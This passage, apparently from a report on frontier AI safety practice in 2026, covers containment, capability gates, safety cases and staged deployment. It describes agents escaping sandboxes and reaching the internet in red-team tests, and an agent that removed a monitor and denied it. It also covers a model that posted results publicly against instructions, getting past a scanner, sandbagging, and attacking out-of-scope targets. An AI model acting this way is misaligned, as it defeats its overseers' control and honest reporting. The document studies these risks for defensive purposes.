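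4. The new program harms humans if T stops on I, and otherwise it doesn't.
5. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops on I. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so Harm can't exist.
6. A perfect container must let harmless programs run and stop harmful ones, so it would need Harm. There can therefore be no perfect container for all programs.

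Alfonseca and colleagues added that checking a superintelligent program safely would be difficult in practice, because the container would have to simulate the program without letting it affect anything, and the program's input might be as complex as the state of the world.

The proof appears sound, but *On Controllability of AI* notes that it covers only the general case of arbitrary programs. Turing's result has the same limit. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops, but a program that prints one word and ends clearly will. So will any program that an outside timer cuts off after ten minutes. A developer has to contain one particular system in one set-up, and can choose a set-up that is easier to reason about.

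The proof also requires the container to be right about every program. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious container that runs only the programs it can show to be harmless and refuses the rest. This container would refuse many harmless programs, which is the billing company's trade-off again.

Most real barriers work without predicting harm. A computer without a network connection stays offline whichever program it runs, so an engineer who wants assurance can study the barrier and ignore the agent. The theorem becomes relevant again when something leaves containment, because no general procedure can determine whether the agent's code is safe for the billing company to install. Even then, the company can insist on a change short enough for a programmer to understand.

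Developers don't need to give the guarantee that the theorem rules out. The barriers that failed in 2026 did so for more ordinary reasons, such as leftover keys, shared services and a configuration error.

### When the agent is better at escaping

A more serious problem is that containment matters most for the systems best able to defeat it. An agent that is good at finding software flaws can do more damage outside a sandbox and is also more likely to escape.

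Past success in containing models is a poor guide to how strong a barrier is, because those models may have hardly tested it. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox. A newer, more persistent model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

OpenAI now relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may hold. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent must pass three layers to escape and has a 10 per cent chance of passing each. If the layers fail independently, it escapes one time in 1,000. A more capable agent with a 50 per cent chance at each layer escapes one time in eight, so a fivefold increase in the chance of passing each layer makes escape 125 times as likely. Layers therefore protect very well against an agent that is weak compared with each of them, but this protection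 falls quickly as the agent improves. If the layers all depend on the same piece of software, a single flaw could defeat them all.

In September, OpenAI tested its containment layers by ordering teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in software that OpenAI uses and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. These let the agents leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. It said the tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, but that does not rule out harder ways.

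One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The strength of an AI developer's containment therefore depends partly on how well other people maintain the software it uses.

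Telling an agent to escape and seeing whether it can is a good test of containment because staff don't need to know the agent's goals. But an agent that wanted to escape later would have a reason to hide its best discovery, so outside testers and ordinary security work are still necessary. In a 2026 pilot review, evaluators at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the fixes.

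Defenders of containment can reply that even a temporary barrier is useful. While an agent is still too weak to escape reliably, the barrier lets people observe it safely and gives them time to repair faults and improve alignment.

If developers catch a contained agent trying to escape, they learn something important about it with little harm done. If it never tries, they learn much less. An agent that thinks the barrier is strong may comply because its chance of escaping is too low to make an attempt worthwhile, and it may behave differently once the barrier is gone. Good behaviour in a sandbox is therefore weak grounds for removing the sandbox, though it is better evidence if the agent has passed up opportunities to escape that it had reason to think were real.

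The time containment gives developers is useful only if they know roughly when it will run out. It would last longer if defences improved along with the models, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Human engineers probably couldn't keep up on their own. But containment would then depend on the guarding models behaving well, and Carlsmith warns that guards might cooperate with the agent they are guarding. Containment at one company also doesn't restrain the systems its rivals are building.

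### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work several times after the Hugging Face breach. It first stopped using frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed these workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. OpenAI clarified in a later post that the summer pause had not halted all its research.

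The next pause followed the incident of 20 September, when an agent reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. It also expected to have to pause again as AI develops. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, but the company did not announce this until 23 October.

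In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It separately delayed pretraining, the first phase of training, for new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said it had decided on this delay independently of any safety incidents, so the delay shouldn't count as a response to its models' breaches.

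| What stopped | Has it resumed? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's use of frontier models with code or internet tools in research clusters, July | In part by 18 August, one workload at a time |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release, summer | Yes, after two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run, summer | Yes, on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra* |
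| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models, 20 September | Yes, on 1 October |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments, August | Unclear |

OpenAI's changes during the pauses probably matter more than how long the pauses lasted. The company removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced accounts' permanent privileges, and designed its network so that breaking into one service does not by itself give access to the internet. Frontier models now train without live internet access. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. By August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

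OpenAI also tried to stop misbehaving agents faster. In the system it described in August, monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the work. An order to stop could therefore take about an hour to arrive. By November, OpenAI had a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of such an order. The September run continued for more than two hours after a person began reviewing the alert, so a faster switch would not have helped much unless someone had also decided sooner to use it.

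### Safety cases for training

A developer that resumes training after a breach should be able to explain why the next run will be safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied it to decisions about developing AI systems as well as deploying them.

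On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed something similar for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

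The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting faults in their tasks, and should penalise attempts to do so. They should use snapshots of the model taken during training to attack the sandboxes, the systems around them and every service the model could access, including stored copies of web pages. They should also keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter afterwards, which serves the second purpose Babcock and colleagues gave for containment, keeping observations accurate.

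The case for a particular run might be that it can't do serious damage outside the developer's own computers. Three claims could support this: the model can't reach the internet, monitors would notice if it did, and staff could stop it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, and listing them separately makes the gaps easier to see. Before July, OpenAI could not have supported the claim about monitors for every run, because it wasn't monitoring every run in which models used tools.

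It is difficult to make a safety case for training because the model changes while the case is in force, and it may become better at hacking during a run. Developers can sensibly respond by using snapshots of the model from the run to attack the barrier. Each test covers only the model as it was at that point, so the frequency of the tests matters as much as their thoroughness.

It also matters who can reject the safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, says several senior managers should review it, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each should have a veto. The managers responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. These rules give staff good reasons to care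 about safety, but all the reviewers work for the company that loses money when a run stops. In November, OpenAI said its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observed that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute wants to help companies develop better practices rather than impose requirements.

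OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to employees' later use of the model. The 2024 paper on safety cases focuses mainly on that internal use. In October, agents doing coding work inside OpenAI switched off security alerts and removed a monitor.

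## How do capability thresholds work?

A barrier protects people only while the model it contains cannot get past it. Capability gates are meant to show developers when a new model could get past the barriers that contained the previous one. Most gates now in use depend on a model's capabilities and ignore its goals, which may seem odd when the concern is that it will seek power.

### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

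In the summer of 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach the highest level in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI went through every step of capability gating for Astra, from naming a threat to releasing the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025, describes how each kind of severe harm could come about and sets measurable thresholds. It tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger belongs on this list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

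Each kind of ability has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places a model at Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

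OpenAI then tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100 per cent. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Security experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser into the underlying computer, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

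Comparing these results with the threshold required judgement, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it tightened its controls at once. It did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until 1 September. If the rule had required proof, OpenAI would have continued developing Astra for more than three weeks under controls meant for weaker models.

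The last step is to apply safeguards or stop. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, noted at the time that the company had not yet done so. OpenAI specified them in August 2026, when it already had Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new security controls and let other work continue. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It released the model on 3 September after judging that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

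The gate delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but OpenAI had fixed only half of it in advance. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework during the same weeks. A developer that writes the conditions for passing a gate while preparing a release will be tempted to choose conditions it can meet in time.

### Criminals and the model itself

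OpenAI planned for two ways Astra could do harm. Criminals might use it to attack critical systems, or the model might take harmful actions nobody had authorised.

OpenAI tried to prevent criminal use of Astra by training it to refuse dangerous requests and limiting who could use its most advanced hacking skills. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 per cent. OpenAI relied on alignment training and on monitors that can stop a task to prevent unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

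The risk of criminal misuse justifies a gate before release, but it gives much less reason to restrict how OpenAI's own staff use the model before then, provided that nobody can steal it. The gate extends to training and internal use because the model itself might take unauthorised actions, which OpenAI gave as a reason for the controls there. This is the clearest practical difference that the power-seeking argument makes to the Astra gate, although the risk of an agent misreading its instructions would justify the same controls.

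OpenAI also tested what Astra would do with its abilities. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face breach, and added tempting but forbidden shortcuts. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked one of the model's steps, and Astra never tried to get round the block.

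These are good results, but they come from situations much like those in which OpenAI already knew its models misbehaved. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, however, Astra attacked targets outside its scope. It seems that evidence of a model's restraint may not carry over from one test to the next, although evidence of its ability to hack usually does.

### The inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer can give for the safety of an AI system. The simplest is *inability*, the claim that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. For a particular threat, it runs as follows:

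1. To cause this disaster, the model would have to be able to do a certain task.
2. The model fails at the task, even when testers do all they can to help it succeed.
3. The model therefore can't cause the disaster, whatever it wants.

Suppose a developer is afraid that a model will copy itself to rented computers and keep running there. The model would need to get hold of its own weights, pay for the computers and set itself up on them. If it can't set itself up even with weeks of coaching, its chance of success is so close to zero that the developer doesn't need to know whether it would try to escape.

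Capability thresholds measure ability, even though the worry is about motive, because testers can find out whether a model can solve a problem. If a model can't do a task that a route to disaster requires, it can't cause disaster by that route, whatever its goals. The disputes about maximisers, random desires and the meaning of "most goals" don't affect this conclusion.

The argument depends on choosing the right task. A model that can't set itself up on other computers might persuade an employee to do it, or get help from another model. It might also succeed later, with better tools. Developers therefore have to consider these other routes, set the threshold some way below the dangerous level, and repeat the tests when the tools improve.

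Passing a capability test is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous than failing one is that it's safe. When Astra passed the Critical threshold, OpenAI lost one argument for the model's safety but gained no evidence that Astra would attack anyone. Whether a gate closes or stays open doesn't indicate whether a model seeks power.

### What has to replace it

For a single threat, the risk can be broken into three factors:

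P(harm) = P(able) × P(tries | able) × P(not stopped | able and tries).

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of being able to cause a disaster, the risk is at most 1 per cent, even if the model is certain to try and nobody is likely to stop it. If a later model is certainly able to cause one, the developer has to show that the other two factors keep the risk at 1 per cent. For instance, the model might have a 5 per cent chance of trying and a 20 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the chance of trying with much confidence.

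Clymer and colleagues described three other arguments a developer can make. In a *control* argument, the developer claims that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe given the measures around it, such as monitors and restricted access. This argument concerns the last factor, and tests like OpenAI's, in which agents tried to break out of their sandboxes, can support it. In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer claims that the system wouldn't cause a catastrophe even though it could. This argument concerns the chance that the system would try, and it is subject to all the difficulties of testing what models tend to do. In a *deference* argument, people rely on the judgement of AI advisers they have good reason to believe. Clymer and colleagues reserved this argument for systems much more powerful than those of 2024.

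Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several of these when assessing the danger of a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting. Its first claim, which is close to an inability claim, is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It then claims that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. The support for this last claim includes experience with earlier models and deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models in training.

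If Anthropic is wrong about unknown misalignment, preventing a catastrophe would depend on its safeguards, which the report rates as only "somewhat likely" to succeed. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from claims about the models' covert abilities and goals. Anthropic also listed ways it might be mistaken. For example, covert abilities could be stronger than it believes, and abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

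### Loss of control in the company frameworks

Many of the three leading companies' capability thresholds concern misuse. A threshold for help with biological weapons, for example, covers the risk that a model gives someone planning an attack the knowledge they lack, so it doesn't depend on the power-seeking argument.

OpenAI has no threshold specifically for power-seeking or loss of control. The nearest equivalents are its thresholds for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, capabilities that OpenAI says could create new challenges for human control. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interprets a High rating in cybersecurity as requiring safeguards against misuse before release and, probably, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI studies sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) and a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided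 as separate "research categories", but has not set thresholds for them that trigger safeguards.

Until 2026, Anthropic used AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models passed each threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) now centres on a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, in which the company must argue that the danger is acceptable. The August report has a chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

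The policy also contains a threshold for the automation of AI research, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes as the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had reached this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

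As Zinner pointed out, the two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. They also show how much this gate differs from the inability argument. No test of one model can determine whether an organisation of people and models is progressing twice as fast, and if Anthropic waited until the doubling was obvious, the models it was worried about would already exist. A forecast gives earlier warning but is easier to dispute than a test score.

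Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to a gate for power-seeking. Besides thresholds for misuse and AI research, the September 2025 version has two levels of *instrumental reasoning*. At level 1, a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The remedy is an automatic monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At level 2, a model could undermine control even with such a monitor, and Google DeepMind left the remedy to future research.

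These levels apply the inability argument to scheming. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) built five tests of a model's ability to get around oversight and eleven of its ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. They argued that a model that fails these tests almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability, but the best models are now far more capable.

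| Company | Gates that rest mainly on misuse | Nearest gate to loss of control | What triggers it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | A High or Critical rating | Security and other safeguards; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Automation of AI research; misalignment in high-stakes settings | For research, a doubled pace of progress | A published argument that the risk is acceptable |
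| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Instrumental reasoning | Enough situational awareness and stealth to threaten control | Automatic monitoring at level 1; nothing settled at level 2 |

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

A capability threshold constrains a developer only if the developer will stop when it can't meet the conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the promise that Anthropic would pause without such safeguards even if other developers did not. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments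 that depend on competitors.

Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as the result of more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and added measures to make its decisions more transparent. Critics saw the revision as a retreat. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't provide enough assurance about the risk.

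Calvin's description seems fair, although Anthropic still holds models back, as it did when it delayed pretraining this autumn. When its shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. But outsiders who object when the company goes ahead now have to dispute its judgement, because they can no longer point to a rule it has broken.

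### What the law requires

So far, legislators have largely let developers choose the thresholds and have focused on making them publish and follow their own rules.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest on loss of control. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control, defined as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code lists power-seeking among the tendencies that may cause such risks. Signatories must define risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and may proceed with development or release only if they judge the risk acceptable.

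California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute, in one of a few listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. One listed way is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

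Developers in California must also report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that removed its monitor in October 2026 and then denied it fits the first part of that description. It is much less clear that the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, since nobody outside the company was harmed.

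New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the act, including its treatment of catastrophic risk, close to California's law, though developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York and 15 days in California.

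When a law enforces a company's published framework, the company has a reason to promise little in it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its obligations in California and Europe. It covers loss of control, but OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond the law. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker document for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the law constrains internal use least, and that is where unauthorised actions by the model are a greater worry than misuse by customers.

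### When a model passes every test

The inability argument works only if the model fails at something. Once a model solves every task in a test, the test cannot show how much more the model could do. Astra had already solved every task in ExploitBench.

The same thing has happened to the best-known measure of how long AI agents can work by themselves. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. This measure could still work for a gate at eight hours but not for one at 100, because models with horizons of 20 and 200 hours might get much the same score.

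Harder tasks are slow and expensive to make. Someone has to write a problem that takes an expert several weeks, measure how long experts really take, and make sure that no model has seen the answer. In the meantime, developers must rely on expert judgement or treat the threshold as passed when they can't show otherwise. OpenAI took the second, more cautious approach with Astra on 7 August. That approach may hold back harmless models.

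### When a model fails on purpose

A test score shows what a model can do only if the model tries. An agent that expects a high score to bring restrictions has a reason to do badly, because restrictions could keep it from its goal, just as being switched off would keep the coffee robot from its own. The inability argument assumes that testers have brought out the model's best performance, so it then depends on the model's motives.

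Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Sandbagging* that models can deliberately underperform. When instructed to underperform, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did worse on questions about dangerous subjects but maintained their scores on general ones. The researchers also trained models to hide particular knowledge unless the user gave a password. The models were following instructions or training, so the experiments don't show that a model would choose to underperform for its own ends.

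Further training can recover a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly without a password, then trained them on examples of good work. A few high-quality examples were often enough to restore the full ability. The method was less reliable with poor examples, which is a problem for the hardest tasks because there may be no human expert who can supply good ones.

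To sandbag well, a model must recognise the test, work out which ability the testers care about, and underperform by a believable amount. Weak models probably can't do all of this consistently, so the inability argument is safest for models well below a threshold. A low score is suspicious when the model is strong in every related subject.

### A threshold based on monitoring

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Earlier in November, OpenAI had explained that a model that intends to cheat is easier to monitor if it writes down that intention.

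This would bring a gate closer to the worry about motive. Like Google DeepMind's second level of instrumental reasoning, the gate would depend on whether people would still notice if the model were doing something they didn't want, which depends on the monitors as much as on the model. Better monitoring could therefore move a model to the right side of the threshold without any change to the model itself.

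To decide when a model has reached each threshold, OpenAI wants to use *perplexity*, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the text has *N* words and the model gives each word *w*ᵢ the probability P(*w*ᵢ) after reading the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln P(*w*ᵢ)).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If it improves and gives each one a probability of 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. (Models actually work with pieces of words, which doesn't change the idea.)

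Models are not about to reach a top score on perplexity, and it may be harder to fake than an exam because the first phase of training directly rewards a model for predicting text well. But it doesn't show which dangerous skills a model has. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as reasoning step by step. OpenAI published its models' perplexity results to help create a common yardstick, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders can't check them.

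### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI chose the tests for Astra, interpreted the results and decided that its safeguards were sufficient. A company that judges its own model has an obvious interest in concluding that it can sell it. In the two most prominent decisions of 2026, however, the companies acted against their immediate interests. OpenAI declared Astra Critical, and Anthropic declared that its research threshold had been met. These examples are encouraging, but outsiders cannot know how often a company has seen borderline results and declared nothing.

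Outsiders have begun to check some of the judgements. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI. This finding concerned progress that had already happened, and it is close to what Anthropic's own threshold describes. METR also questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's newsletter. Since April, the trust that oversees Anthropic has had the authority to request an external review of these reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy.

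The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) describes a more thorough arrangement, in which Anthropic gave six external researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have. This lets reviewers see borderline cases that a published report may leave out. The article also proposes borrowing from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that requires company managers to assess their financial controls and, in many public companies, requires independent auditors to verify the assessment. Auditors of AI companies could do the same for critical safety controls.

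None of these reviewers can block a model's training or release. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation that would change this. According to Mathur's summary in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, government agencies or licensed organisations would run their own tests, and regulators could block both training and release. OpenAI's proposal, which followed within hours, leaves open how its limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

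## What does staged deployment reveal about an agent?

Tests before release show how a model behaves in situations its testers thought of. Staged deployment adds evidence from real use.

OpenAI made staged deployment widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published the two middle versions in May and August and the largest in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

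The staged release of GPT-2 tested how people would use the model and whether others could tell its writing from a person's. The model's own conduct was not the worry, because it had no tools and could only produce text. OpenAI also could not recall a version after releasing it, since anyone who had downloaded it could keep it. OpenAI's leading models of 2026 stay on computers it controls, and customers send them requests, so the company can withdraw a model or narrow what the model may do.

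### The stages of GPT-6 Astra

A developer planning a stage has to decide who may use the model, what it may do for them, what to monitor, and which findings would justify moving to the next stage or pulling back. OpenAI had to make all these decisions for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment evaluations before its own staff could use it. The company then restricted internal use for an initial period before making the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent. A limited set of outside organisations gained access on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow "over the coming days".

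OpenAI widened permissions on a separate timetable. It at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyday work, Astra's default instructions are to ask the user before certain steps, such as purchases. When OpenAI tested the model in mock workplaces with deliberately ambiguous requests, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8 per cent without these instructions and 4.3 per cent with them.

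OpenAI monitors every outside task in which Astra uses tools. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop the work. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may then be able to review the action. For developers who connect their own programs to the model, the task ends.

The decision to move to the next stage looks like the weakest part of staged deployment. If ordinary subscribers get access only a few days after the first organisations, there is little time to learn from the first group. Companies also have reasons to keep such gaps short. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the staggered rollout frustrated users, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon. Most of the wait came before the launch. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026)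 that the release was some weeks late because of the pause after the Hugging Face breach and the extra safety work that followed.

### Why developers held models back

OpenAI staged Astra because criminals might misuse it and because the model itself might act without authorisation. Developers gave a single main reason in the other cases:

| Model | Access at first | Stated reason for holding back |
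|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Smallest version only | Misuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Limited, with no public release | Misuse |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, 2026 | Limited, monitored internal use, which OpenAI then suspended | The model's own conduct |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Restricted internal use, then selected organisations | Both |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | No public access | The model's own conduct |

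The evidence about Mythos Preview is thin. FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026) reported that Anthropic was keeping it private because of "exploitation risks", which suggests that the company was worried about what people would do with it.

The long-horizon model is the best published example of a stage revealing something that tests had missed. OpenAI designed it to work by itself for very long periods, and announced in May 2026 that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. OpenAI later described what else the model had done during limited internal use. In one case, staff asked it to work on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's chat system. The competition's instructions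 asked for results on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted its results there. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and got past a scanner that had blocked its first attempt.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because each step of an evasion can look acceptable by itself. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

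The replay mainly shows that the safeguards can catch failures OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI also could not fully undo the effects of the public submission. It closed the submission quickly, but several competitors had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries.

OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported Jain's view that it is hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

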